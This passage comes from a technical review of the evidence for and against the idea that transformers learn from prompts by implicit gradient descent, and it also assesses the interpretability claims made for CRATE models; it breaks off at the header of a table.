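In other experiments, transformers did better than least squares. In *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty* (March 2026), Cao, Trinh and colleagues tested 12-layer models on regression with skewed coefficients, correlated inputs and several kinds of unusual noise. In the hardest case, the noise had infinite variance, so a few labels were wildly wrong. Least squares and ridge regression stopped improving as the prompt grew, while the transformer's error kept falling. When the coefficients were always positive, the transformer also beat the standard methods on prompts of up to about 30 examples.

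These findings conflict with the failures less than they seem to. Cao and colleagues tested the models for unusual inputs on the same distribution they were trained on. They trained the models for unusual noise to minimise absolute error, which gives less weight to extreme labels than squared error does. The results show that training can adapt a transformer to unusual data, but they don't show that a trained transformer can handle a change that was absent from its training. The researchers suggest that the models infer the distribution of the coefficients from the prompt, but a model trained only on positive coefficients could have learned during training that they are positive.

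Both sets of results fit the idea that training pushes a model towards the best predictions for its training data. Such a model can beat least squares on data with regularities it can exploit, and do worse where those regularities no longer hold.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* by limiting the number of hidden weight vectors, or tasks, in the training data. The best strategy for a fixed list of tasks is to memorise them and average their weights according to how well each task fits the prompt. The best strategy for new Gaussian tasks is ridge regression. Suppose a model has memorised the weights 1 and 2, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt contains the single example $(1,5)$. The memorising strategy estimates the weight as almost exactly 2 and can never give a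 higher estimate, while ridge regression gives $5/1.25 = 4$.

With eight input coordinates and up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers matched the memorising strategy and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, they moved towards ridge regression. The turning point came between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). More training data on the same tasks made models below this point more like memorisers and models above it more like ridge regression. Models above the turning point made the best predictions for the wider distribution the tasks came from, even though memorising the training tasks would still have given a lower training loss.

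The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coordinates doubled. Penalising large weights during training lowered it, and making small models wider or deeper raised it, which suggests that limited capacity favours the general strategy.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the choice between memorising and generalising as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They studied linear regression, classification, and estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn. In all three tasks, models behaved mostly like either a memorising predictor or a general one, so Wurgaft and colleagues treat a model's output as a weighted average of the two. The weight shifts towards the predictor that fits the training data better, but a preference for simplicity counts against the memoriser, which has to store every task.

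A simplified calculation shows why a model might first learn the general strategy and later abandon it. Suppose storing the tasks takes 1,000 extra bits and saves 0.01 bits on each training example. Memorising them reduces the total number of bits only after 100,000 examples. With more tasks, storage takes more bits and saves fewer per example, so the switch takes disproportionately longer. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted this pattern and found it in their models. With only three free parameters and no access to the weights, their formula almost perfectly predicted the models' outputs, including in training conditions they hadn't used to fit it.

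It also raises the question of whether models above Raventós and colleagues' threshold would eventually memorise if trained for long enough. Raventós and colleagues saw no such change when they trained small models for four times as long, but the delay grows so quickly that even this may have been too short.

Neither study identifies the steps inside the network. Task diversity has a limited effect on the range of data a model can handle. Raventós and colleagues tested their models on new tasks drawn from the same Gaussian distribution as the training tasks. Naim and colleagues trained their models with a new polynomial in every prompt, the greatest diversity possible within a given range, and the models still failed outside that range.

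### Could the algorithm be valid within a range?

A defender of the gradient-descent account could reply that every real implementation has limits. A calculator performs addition even though it fails on numbers with too many digits, and a transformer might likewise run an approximate regression algorithm that works only for moderate values.

In the experiments, models tested on scaled coefficients were accurate within their training range and still roughly right at twice that range. When Naim and colleagues trained a model on inputs and coefficients between $-5$ and 5, its error on straight lines stayed at or below 0.03 for coefficients up to 5. The error rose to 0.12 at 7 and 1.61 at 10. The error at 10 was about 4% of the average squared label. The model trained on the narrower range had a relative error of about 2% at twice its limit.

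Widening the training range raised the error on coefficients up to 1 to 0.01, about a thousand times the narrower model's error. Training on values up to 100 with the same procedure left errors above 2,000 even on small coefficients. When inputs come from directions or intervals not seen in training, accuracy seems to fall soon or immediately outside the training range, even if the values are no larger than before.

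These limits are not what we would expect if the models were running gradient descent with a limited range. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the inputs are too large for its step size, but the size of the labels does not affect its stability. Naim and colleagues tried dividing each prompt's labels by their own scale and multiplying the prediction by that scale afterwards, which should have fixed the problem if the cause were inaccurate arithmetic on large numbers. This reduced the error far outside the training range, but raised it from 0.000009 to 0.10 within it.

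The data support the claim that, within the training range, these deeper softmax models closely approximate what a good regression method would predict. Showing that they carry out the method's steps would need other evidence. The evidence is much stronger for a single layer of linear attention, because Zhang and colleagues' formula also predicts its mistakes, including their size.

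## Do pretrained language models learn from prompts by gradient descent?

Unlike the small regression models, a pretrained language model wasn't trained only on prompts full of examples, yet it can sort film reviews into positive and negative when given a few labelled ones in its prompt. If it does this by gradient descent, we need to know what the gradient descent adjusts. In the regression construction, it adjusts a small implicit model. A stronger proposal is that the examples act like fine-tuning, as if someone had continued training the language model's own weights on them.

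### Prompting as implicit fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the bolder proposal. Their derivation begins with an ordinary linear layer with weights $W_0$. Gradient descent changes these weights by $\sum_i e_i x_i^\top$, where $x_i$ is a training input and $e_i$ is an error signal (minus the step size times the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output). For a new input $x$, the trained layer computes

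$$W_0x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

The sum is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values.

Dai and colleagues then run the argument in reverse. They drop the softmax from an attention head and separate the example tokens $x'_i$ from the rest of the prompt. For a query vector $q$, the head's output becomes

$$\Big(W_{\text{ZSL}} + \sum_i (W_Vx'_i)(W_Kx'_i)^\top\Big)\,q,$$

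where $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ contains the contribution of the other tokens. The examples act like a change to a weight matrix, and Dai and colleagues call the values $W_Vx'_i$ "meta-gradients".

The reverse argument has a gap because $e_i$ in the original formula comes from a loss, but nothing in the second formula makes $W_Vx'_i$ measure an error. A key of 2 and a value of 3 add 6 to the implicit weight whether the right answer is 10 or $-10$. If $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the keys and values, the change in the implicit weights is always a gradient step on $-\sum_i v_i\cdot Wk_i$, but this function generally has no minimum and may be unrelated to the task. The regression construction avoids this problem because its value matrix computes the implicit model's error.

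The case for the proposal therefore rests on experiments. Dai and colleagues tested two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification datasets. They compared giving a model up to 32 examples in its prompt with fine-tuning it on the same examples. The fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices and took one step per example, in the order of the prompt.

| Measure | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Random comparison |
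|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that prompting also made | 85.6% | 89.4% | not reported |
| Cosine similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 |
| Rank correlation of attention to the example tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 |

A correction is a test item that the model got wrong without examples and right after fine-tuning. The high shares are less impressive than they look, because prompting was more accurate than fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and a method that gets most items right will also get most of these right. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the smaller model scored 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. Prompting made 91.8% of fine-tuning's corrections, slightly below its 92.7% accuracy on all the sentences. The accuracy gap is also a problem for the proposal,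 since two equivalent procedures should score the same.

Dai and colleagues also added a momentum-like term to attention, which raised average accuracy on six prompting tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the term also makes attention favour recent tokens, which they note was already known to help language models.

### Untrained networks score about as well

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on the 1.3B model and found a flaw in the second measure. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each attention output to length 1 before computing how much it changed, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the original output is $z$, and prompting and fine-tuning add noise $r$ and $r'$, unrelated to $z$ and to each other, each with three times the squared length of $z$. Both new outputs are about twice as long as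 $z$, so after rescaling the two changes are about $(r-z)/2\lVert z\rVert$ and $(r'-z)/2\lVert z\rVert$. Because they share the term $-z$, their cosine similarity is about 1/4, higher than either average in the table. Without the rescaling, the average similarity in the repeated experiment fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

Deutch and colleagues also added a baseline that the original study lacked, a network with random weights. Such a network can't learn from prompts, so any similarity it shows must come from the architecture or the measure. Across five datasets, the corrected similarity of the output changes averaged 0.09 for both the trained and untrained networks. For changes in attention weights, the trained network averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, but most of that difference came from a single dataset.

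Another reason to doubt that prompting mimics fine-tuning is that the two give early layers different information. In fine-tuning, the change to an early layer depends on gradients that pass back through every later layer. In a forward pass, an early layer has no access to what later layers will compute. Deutch and colleagues therefore tried a form of fine-tuning with the same limit. They applied the model's final output matrix to each layer's output, computed the loss of the resulting prediction, and used it to adjust that layer alone. The similarity of output changes rose from 0.102 to 0.167, and the similarity of attention-weight changes rose from 0.267 to 0.336.

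These scores are still low, and Deutch and colleagues warn that the new method's larger gradients might explain the improvement. The results are compatible with a weaker correspondence, in which each layer does something like a local gradient step, but the claim that prompting resembles ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model has lost most of its support.

### Do real weights look like the constructed ones?

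Shen and colleagues, who had distinguished between whether suitable weights exist and whether training produces them, compared a real model's weights with those of the regression construction. In that construction, the query and key matrices keep only the input. With LLaMA-7B's vector size of 4,096 for both input and output, each matrix would have about 67 million entries, of which 4,096 would be 1 and the rest, more than 99.99%, would be 0. About 75% of the value matrix would also be 0. Shen and colleagues found far fewer near-zero entries in LLaMA-7B.

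This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates. If we rotate the constructed layer's vector space, and rotate its matrices to match, the layer computes the same thing but almost none of the entries in the matrices are zero. We have no reason to expect ordinary training to favour the coordinates that make the matrices sparse. A better test would use properties that rotation doesn't change, such as the rank of the matrices.

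Two further objections concern how a model could acquire and keep such weights. The constructed output matrix contains the number of examples, so one set of weights suits only one length of prompt. This limits the linear formula, but softmax attention computes an average and so adjusts to the number of examples automatically. Shen and colleagues also found that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, learned from prompts about equally well between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps while its weights kept changing. But many different sets of weights can carry out the same algorithm, so the model could still have been using a single algorithm throughout.

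### The order of the examples

Shen and colleagues tested the prediction that the order of examples shouldn't matter by giving LLaMA-7B eight labelled news articles in ten different orders and measuring how much its output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied much more than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples with plain gradient descent or its common variants, stochastic gradient descent and Adam. GPT-J and Qwen-7B gave similar results.

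This is good evidence against a gradient step on the whole set of examples, but a learner that takes one example at a time also depends on order. Suppose it fits $y = wx$ from $w = 0$ with steps of size 0.1. If it sees $(1,2)$ and then $(2,2)$, the weight goes to 0.2 and then 0.52. In the opposite order, it goes to 0.4 and then 0.56. Deutch and colleagues make this argument and note that Dai and colleagues had already fine-tuned one example at a time. Shen and colleagues tested stochastic gradient descent, but they went through the examples up to 200 times, measuring every 20 passes, and found that order mattered less as training went on. Their tests don't fully answer the argument, because a forward pass reads the prompt only once.

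The architecture can also cause order effects. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) cites work by Egressy and Stühmer, who could prove that a decoder treats all orders alike only after replacing both its position encoding and its causal mask. A single layer of linear attention with a causal mask but no position encodings would give the same answer to the final query in any order, because the query attends to every example. In deeper layers, though, each example's representation already reflects the examples before it. Sensitivity to order therefore rules out the simplest version of the account, but it can't distinguish an online form of gradient descent from an unrelated algorithm.

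### Prompting and fine-tuning on four datasets

Shen and colleagues also compared the outputs of the two procedures directly, measuring accuracy and the ten most probable tokens under each. They used LLaMA-7B with one, two, four or eight examples from AGNews (news topics), SST-2, CB and RTE. The last two test whether one statement follows from another. They fine-tuned either the whole model or the value matrix of a single layer in the middle or near the end.

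In most settings, prompting was more accurate than fine-tuning and improved faster as the number of examples grew. Fine-tuning on eight examples reached 42% accuracy on AGNews and 49% on SST-2, and fine-tuning on 512 reached 69% and 75%. The top ten tokens differed more between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. With one example, some version of fine-tuning roughly matched the accuracy of prompting on every dataset, but which version did so varied between datasets.

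Shen and colleagues also made the token comparison between fine-tuned models, varying the learning rate and the length of training, and most pairs had little overlap too. Since two runs of gradient descent can differ this much, low overlap between prompting and fine-tuning isn't enough to show that prompting uses a different algorithm.

The experiments may also not have tested the right inner step. Up to 200 passes over eight examples will overfit a model with 7 billion parameters, whereas in the regression account a few steps adjust a much smaller implicit model. Fine-tuning one value matrix comes closer, but no one knows where such an implicit model would be in LLaMA-7B, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search every subset of the weights. They also concede that their target, equivalence for any pretrained model and any well-defined task, may be too strong. Their results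 are strong evidence against Dai and colleagues' proposal, but much weaker evidence against a regression-like step somewhere in the network.

### An exact identity for any context

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found a way to write the effect of a prompt as a weight change without dropping the softmax. Let $W$ be the first matrix of the MLP that follows attention. Let $a$ be the attention output for some token when the examples are missing, and $a+\delta$ the output when they are present. The MLP begins by computing $W(a+\delta)$. We get the same result by removing the examples and changing the matrix:

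$$\left(W + \frac{W\delta a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\right)a = Wa + W\delta\,\frac{a^\top a}{\lVert a\rVert^2} = W(a+\delta).$$

The added matrix has rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of a single vector, here $W\delta$. Of all the changes to $W$ that give this result, it has the smallest sum of squared entries. If $W$ is the identity, $a = (2,0)$ and $\delta = (0,1)$, the added matrix is

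$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and the changed layer turns $(2,0)$ into $(2,1)$, as required. Residual connections require a change to a bias vector as well. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar result for a block modelled on Google's Gemma.

The identity requires only that $a$ isn't zero. It holds whether $\delta$ comes from ten labelled reviews, a shopping list or random characters. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that it also holds for untrained weights, and for recurrent networks, which have no attention. The identity therefore can't show that a model has learned anything from its prompt, because it would hold even if the model hadn't.

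Dherin and colleagues then write the successive changes, one per prompt token, as steps of gradient descent. They note that any sequence of additions to $W$ can be written this way, because adding a matrix $G$ is always a gradient step on some linear function of $W$. The energy account was equally flexible when each input could have its own energy function.

The weight change also differs from fine-tuning because it depends on the token being processed, whereas fine-tuning produces the same weights for every input. For another token with $a = (1,1)$, the matrix above adds $(0, 0.5)$, even if the examples would have added something different. An informative test would therefore compute a single weight change from some queries and check whether it can replace the examples for other queries.

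Dherin and colleagues ran this test on a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression. They fitted a single change to as many as 100 queries and applied it to 100 new ones. As the number of fitted queries grew, the error on the new queries approached that of the model with the examples in its prompt. The identity doesn't guarantee this result, but regression is a favourable case because the hidden weights capture everything that can be learned from the examples.

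Their other results also concern regression. With linear attention and specially chosen weights, the implicit change becomes one gradient step on the squared error. This again shows only that suitable weights exist. In a transformer trained on regression, the implicit changes pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning the MLP on the same examples. They also shrank as the prompt grew, but those in a recurrent network did not. The shrinking is weak evidence of learning, because attention computes an average, and adding a hundredth item to an average moves it only about a hundredth of the way towards that item.

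Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, extend the approach to prompts that contain a model's earlier answers and their scores. They construct attention weights that combine the answers according to their scores, much like REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. They state that the match is exact only under simplifying conditions, and that it concerns the direction in which representations change.

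### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Other researchers have looked for the mechanism by disabling parts of trained models. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues identified induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and "Marie" appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Curie" next. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds information about the previous token to each token's representation, much as the first layer of von Oswald and colleagues' two-layer regression model joined each output to its input.

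*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, based partly on experiments that disabled heads in small attention-only models. It measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Oddly, disabling most of the other heads raised this measure, apparently because it made ordinary prediction worse and so left more room for context to help.

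Two other groups discovered function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of a task. To find them, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming the capital of a country. They then insert this average into the model while it processes a prompt whose example answers have been shuffled. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the head carries information about the task.

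In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked the heads by each property and took the top 2% of each ranking. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. However, the two properties were correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads scored around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads scored about as high on the function-vector measure.

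The correlation matters because disabling induction heads also disables some heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore disabled up to 20% of a model's heads of one kind while sparing the top 2% of the other. They tested the models on 19 language tasks, with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads lowered it substantially, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, disabling either kind had about the same effect.

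The older measure gave the opposite ranking in models with at least 345 million parameters, with induction heads mattering more for predicting later tokens of a text. Both findings can be right, because getting better at predicting a long document is a different ability from learning a task from ten examples.

Induction heads may still help during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, while function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and no head changed in the other direction.

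A function vector can also restore most of the accuracy a model loses when the example answers in its prompt are shuffled. Yin and Steinhardt found this in most of the models they tested. They added up the average outputs of the top function-vector heads for a task and inserted the sum a third of the way through the model. The sum came from other prompts, so it carried no information about the particular examples in the current one. This suggests that, on these tasks, the examples mainly determine which of its existing abilities the model uses.

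Experiments with random labels support this interpretation. *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which replacing the correct labels with random ones often lowered accuracy only modestly on classification and multiple-choice tasks. A gradient step from zero weights predicts $\sum_i y_i(x_i\cdot x_q)$ up to a constant factor, which averages to zero for any query if the labels are randomly $+1$ or $-1$. Fitting a small classifier to the labels therefore can't be the main source of accuracy on these tasks. The answers do matter on other tasks, such as naming capitals, because shuffling them makes it unclear what the task is.

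Recognising a familiar task can't easily explain all learning from prompts, though. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* tested language models on randomly generated functions and found that their errors approached those of Gaussian-process regression, a strong statistical method for such data. Many algorithms would achieve similar errors, including gradient descent with a suitable kernel. Even where function vectors matter most, knowing which heads carry the task code doesn't explain how the model computes that code from the examples.

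### Do surprising examples have more effect?

Gradient descent makes a larger change when the error is larger, so an unexpected example should affect a model more than an expected one. *Is In-context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* (Zhou, Frank and McCoy, 2024) tested this on unmodified language models using verbs such as "give", which allow both "gave her a book" and "gave a book to her". After reading one form, people and language models are more likely to use it. In people, the effect is stronger when the verb rarely takes that form. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, as did *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024).

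Zhou and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is a form of error-driven learning. Their study tests pretrained models more directly than an algebraic identity does, because the result could have gone the other way. But simple counting, like gradient descent, responds more to surprising examples. Someone who has seen one form nine times and the other once might estimate the first form's frequency at 90%. Another example of the common form raises the estimate to 91%, while an example of the rare form lowers it to 82%.

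In a follow-up, *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) looked for the error signal inside three Llama models. They prompted the models with sentences that used one verb in one form, averaged the vectors representing the next verb, and added the average vector to a run without a prompt. In Llama-2-13B, average vectors from layer 15 onwards pushed the model towards the form in the prompt. Editing the part of the vector that encoded the verb's usual preference changed the size of this push in the predicted way, so the model was using that information.

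The vectors also encoded how unexpected the example had been, and editing this signal changed the model's choices as an error-driven update would. But the unedited vectors didn't reproduce the stronger effect of surprising examples, and the researchers conclude that the model doesn't use the signal when producing its output. The inserted vector replaces only part of what a real prompt does, so an error-driven update could still happen elsewhere in the network.

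## Do these accounts make models explainable and predictable?

We can describe the weighted average in the attention formula equally well as memory retrieval, kernel smoothing, a compression step or a gradient step, so we can't tell from the algebra alone which of these a trained model is performing. To explain the model, an account has to add something the formula leaves open, such as a prediction of what will happen if we change one of the model's internal values.

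### One update under two readings

Suppose a prompt contains example inputs $x_j$ with answers $y_j$, and an attention head gives example $j$ the weight $a_j$ when it processes the query $x_q$. If the head is doing kernel smoothing, it averages the answers:

$$\hat y_q = \sum_j a_j y_j.$$

If it is taking a gradient step, it corrects the predictions $f$ of an implicit model that earlier layers have already built:

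$$\hat y_q = f(x_q) + \sum_j a_j\,\bigl(y_j - f(x_j)\bigr).$$

When the implicit model starts at zero, the gradient-step and averaging formulas are identical, so no prompt can separate them in a one-layer network. In a deeper network, a researcher could separate them by editing a representation. For example, if the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the answers are 10 and 5, both formulas give 9. Suppose the researcher then edits the first example's representation so that it records a prediction of 10 instead of 0. If the head takes gradient steps, the prediction for the query falls to 1, because the first example has no error left to correct, but if the head averages answers, the prediction stays at 9.

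A similar edit could distinguish gradient descent from Newton's method, which Fu and colleagues compared only by how fast predictions improve. In the earlier example with the points $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, two gradient steps take the implicit weight from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5. Suppose a researcher replaces the errors stored after the first layer with those a weight of 3 would produce. Under gradient descent, the next step should halve the distance to the correct weight of 2, giving 2.5. Newton's method, as Fu and colleagues describe it, first approximates an inverse matrix and computes the weight only at the end, so the edit wouldn't affect its next step.

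Both experiments require knowing where the network stores its predictions. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction specifies this, because the second part of each token holds the answer minus the prediction. In a pretrained language model, researchers would first have to find that location.

### Causal abstraction and its limits

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a general theory for tests of this kind, partly to stop researchers from telling "just-so" stories about models. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm and matches each of its variables to some part of the network. If the network implements the algorithm, changing a variable should have the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Researchers often change that part by copying in its values from a run on a different input.

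For example, an algorithm for regression might estimate a weight $w$ from the examples and then multiply it by the query. Suppose prompt A follows the rule $y = 2x$ and has a query of 3, while prompt B follows $y = 5x$. If some part of the network holds $w$, copying that part's activations from B's run into A's run should change A's answer from 6 to 15. Unlike a probe, which can only show that a value is present, this test also shows that the network uses it.

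The result depends heavily on how the researcher matches variables to the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a researcher can map any neural network to any algorithm if the map may be arbitrarily complicated. In the regression example, suppose we match $w$ to the whole set of example tokens at the input, using a map that performs least squares on them. Changing $w$ from 2 to 5 then means rewriting every example answer to follow $y = 5x$. Any network that can do the task will now answer 15, whatever method it uses, so the test succeeds even if only the map performs least squares.

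Most interpretability researchers avoid this by using only linear maps, which they justify with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode features linearly. However, the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues argue that without this restriction there is no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. The problem already affects the evidence for the gradient-descent account. Akyürek and colleagues recovered regression weights from trained models more accurately with nonlinear probes than with linear ones, but a more powerful probe leaves more doubt about whether the network or the probe computed the weights.

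A theory of attention could help by fixing the map in advance. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction specifies which quantity each layer should hold and in what form, so a researcher who tests for exactly that can do little to adjust the map to fit the results.

### Why the formula doesn't fix the role

In *Architecture Before the Formula*, Rosario Freytes (2026) argues that a match between formulas is also not enough because an operation's role in a network depends on the computations that produce its input and use its output. In von Oswald and colleagues' two-layer regression model, for example, the second layer takes a gradient step only because the first layer has copied each output next to its input. With a different first layer, the same second-layer weights would multiply unrelated numbers.

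One of Rosario Freytes's theorems shows, without reference to any particular algorithm, that whether attention adds anything over a purely local operation depends on what earlier layers did, even when they preserved all the information. Suppose one process stores two pieces of information in the first token, while another stores them in separate tokens. Neither process loses anything. An operation that reads only the first token can use both pieces in the first case but only one in the second, where reaching the other piece requires attention.

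This is a problem for any account that analyses one layer at a time. A layer that pulls similar tokens together might be removing noise, or it might be preparing a contrast that the next layer subtracts. Rosario Freytes also shows that two components that now do the same thing can develop differently under further training, so an account that fits a model's present behaviour may not predict the effects of fine-tuning. His results concern exact mathematical models, so finding out what role a particular head plays in a language model still takes experiments.

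### Image segmentation in CRATE

CRATE's designers describe it as a "white-box" network, meaning that the purpose of every layer is known. The best evidence that this makes trained networks easier to interpret comes from work on images. In *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, Yu, Chu and colleagues trained CRATE and the standard vision transformer (ViT) to classify about 14 million labelled photographs. Neither network saw any object outlines during training. The researchers then checked whether the networks' attention maps outlined the objects in a picture.

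For each of 1,449 photographs, they took the attention between a special token used for classification and the image patches, kept the 60% of patches with the highest values, and compared the resulting region with a human-drawn outline. The score is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, scaled from 0 to 100. They also included ViTs trained with DINO, a more elaborate method that uses no labels and was already known to produce attention maps that follow objects.

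| Network | Training | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE | Labels | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| ViT | Labels | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| ViT | DINO | 27.0 | 27.3 |

CRATE clearly beats the ViT trained in the same way, but not the one trained with DINO. The scores are low partly because the method always selects three fifths of the picture, so an object that fills one fifth of the picture can score at most 33.

The scoring also uses the human-drawn outlines to choose the best head for each kind of object, so it measures whether some head follows the object. A researcher without the outlines wouldn't know which head to use. In a harder test, using the patch representations to find and outline objects without any labels, CRATE-Base had an average precision of 1.0 out of 100, compared with 0.4 for the ViT and 1.8 for the DINO version.

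Yu and colleagues also swapped the two parts of the layer separately in the Small networks, which helps to identify the cause.

| Attention | Second step | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE | Sparse coding | 23.9 |
| CRATE | MLP | 22.0 |
| Standard | Sparse coding | 18.4 |
| Standard | MLP | 14.1 |

Replacing only the attention in a ViT raises its score by 7.9 points, so the shared query, key and value matrix accounts for most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the design matters, but weaker evidence that compression does. With a shared matrix, a head can match patches only by similarity, and patches of the same object often look alike. Any theory that led to a shared matrix would therefore predict much the same maps. CRATE's attention step can also raise the coding rate, which it was meant to lower.

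The improvement comes with lower accuracy when models of the same nominal size are compared. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, CRATE-Base classified 79.5% of images correctly, compared with 85.8% for ViT-Base. But ViT-Base has 103 million parameters and CRATE-Base only 39 million, so size may explain much of the gap.

### Knowing the objective and knowing the content

Yu and colleagues also report heads in CRATE that respond to particular body parts. They chose four heads that seemed meaningful on a picture of a horse, then looked at the same heads on other pictures. One responded to animals' legs, and the others responded to bodies, faces and ears. They did not use the derivation to choose these heads, and researchers could examine the heads of any transformer in the same way.

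In CRATE's derivation, each head compresses tokens towards a subspace, but training determines the subspace. Similarly, we may know that a clustering program groups photographs to minimise the distances within each group, but we still have to look at the photographs to find out whether a group contains dogs or pictures taken at night.

When the CRATE papers appeared in 2023, some people interested in AI safety hoped that a mathematical description of what a trained network optimises would let them analyse its safety mathematically. Others replied that there were few concrete measurements of interpretability, and that a convincing test would need a language model with at least 7 billion parameters.

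Even with a perfect derivation, the objective would leave much of the model's behaviour undetermined. Sparse rate reduction measures how spread out and how sparse the token vectors are, but it doesn't involve the final matrix that turns those vectors into words. Two models could have identical token vectors, and so identical values of the objective, while different final matrices made one give sound medical advice and the other dangerous advice. Any proof about safety would need to cover what the vectors represent and how the model uses them.

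### Neuron scores in CRATE language models

In *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, Bai and Ma (2024) tested whether individual neurons are easier to describe in CRATE than in GPT-2. They trained versions of both designs with 1 to 12 layers on up to 160 billion tokens, and widened CRATE's sparse-coding step to match the number of neurons in GPT-2's MLP.

One language model reads excerpts that strongly activate a neuron and writes a description of the neuron. Another model uses only the description to guess how active the neuron will be on each token of the test excerpts. The neuron's score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activity, multiplied by 100. The test excerpts can be random, a mixture of random and strongly activating excerpts, or very short excerpts covering a wide range of activity.

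| Layers | Random (CRATE / GPT-2) | Mixed (CRATE / GPT-2) | Short (CRATE / GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 7.0 / 2.0 | 8.1 / 4.2 | 11.4 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 8.4 / 1.4 | 9.1 / 3.6 | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 8.0 / 5.4 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

CRATE scores higher on every measure except in the one-layer models. Bai and Ma highlight an improvement of up to 103%, which is the six-layer result on random excerpts. In the largest models, the improvement is 7% on mixed excerpts and 3% on short ones.

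All these scores are low. For a neuron with a score of 6.8, the description accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in its activity. CRATE's neurons are somewhat easier to describe on average, but the descriptions still miss most of what they do.

CRATE also predicts text less well than GPT-2. With three layers, its loss is 3.46, compared with GPT-2's 3.11, so its perplexity is about 42% higher. Bai and Ma considered whether CRATE's neurons are simpler only because it is a worse model, but a half-trained CRATE scored lower on interpretability than the fully trained one, which counts against this idea. CRATE's smaller size doesn't seem to explain the result either, since the 12-layer CRATE scored higher on all three measures than a six-layer GPT-2 with the same number of parameters.

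It is less clear that sparsity is what made CRATE's neurons easier to describe. The CRATE activations that Bai and Ma scored were denser than GPT-2's. They reply that the comparison is uneven, because GPT-2 adds its sparse MLP activity back into a dense representation, while CRATE's sparse code carries the whole representation. That is a fair point about the architecture, but the scored activations were still denser, so having fewer neurons active at once can't explain why CRATE's were easier to describe.

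The usual alternative is to leave the model unchanged and train a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. On mixed and random excerpts, CRATE's own neurons scored higher than autoencoder features from GPT-2, but on short excerpts the autoencoder features scored higher. Bai and Ma also trained autoencoders on CRATE. Their figures, averaged over the one-, two- and three-layer models, imply that autoencoders raised the score on short excerpts from about 11 to 17 for CRATE and from about 10 to 17 for GPT-2. On this measure, CRATE's advantage largely disappears when both models are given autoencoders.

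CRATE has a practical advantage when researchers want to change a model's behaviour by activating a chosen feature, because they can activate a CRATE neuron directly. Inserting an autoencoder's output disturbs the model, since that output only approximates the original activity. Bai and Ma give a few examples in which activating a CRATE neuron made related words more likely, but they didn't measure how reliably this works.

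### What the accounts predicted

Explaining a finding afterwards is easier than predicting it. The table lists consequences of each account and what researchers found when they checked them.

| Account | Consequence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
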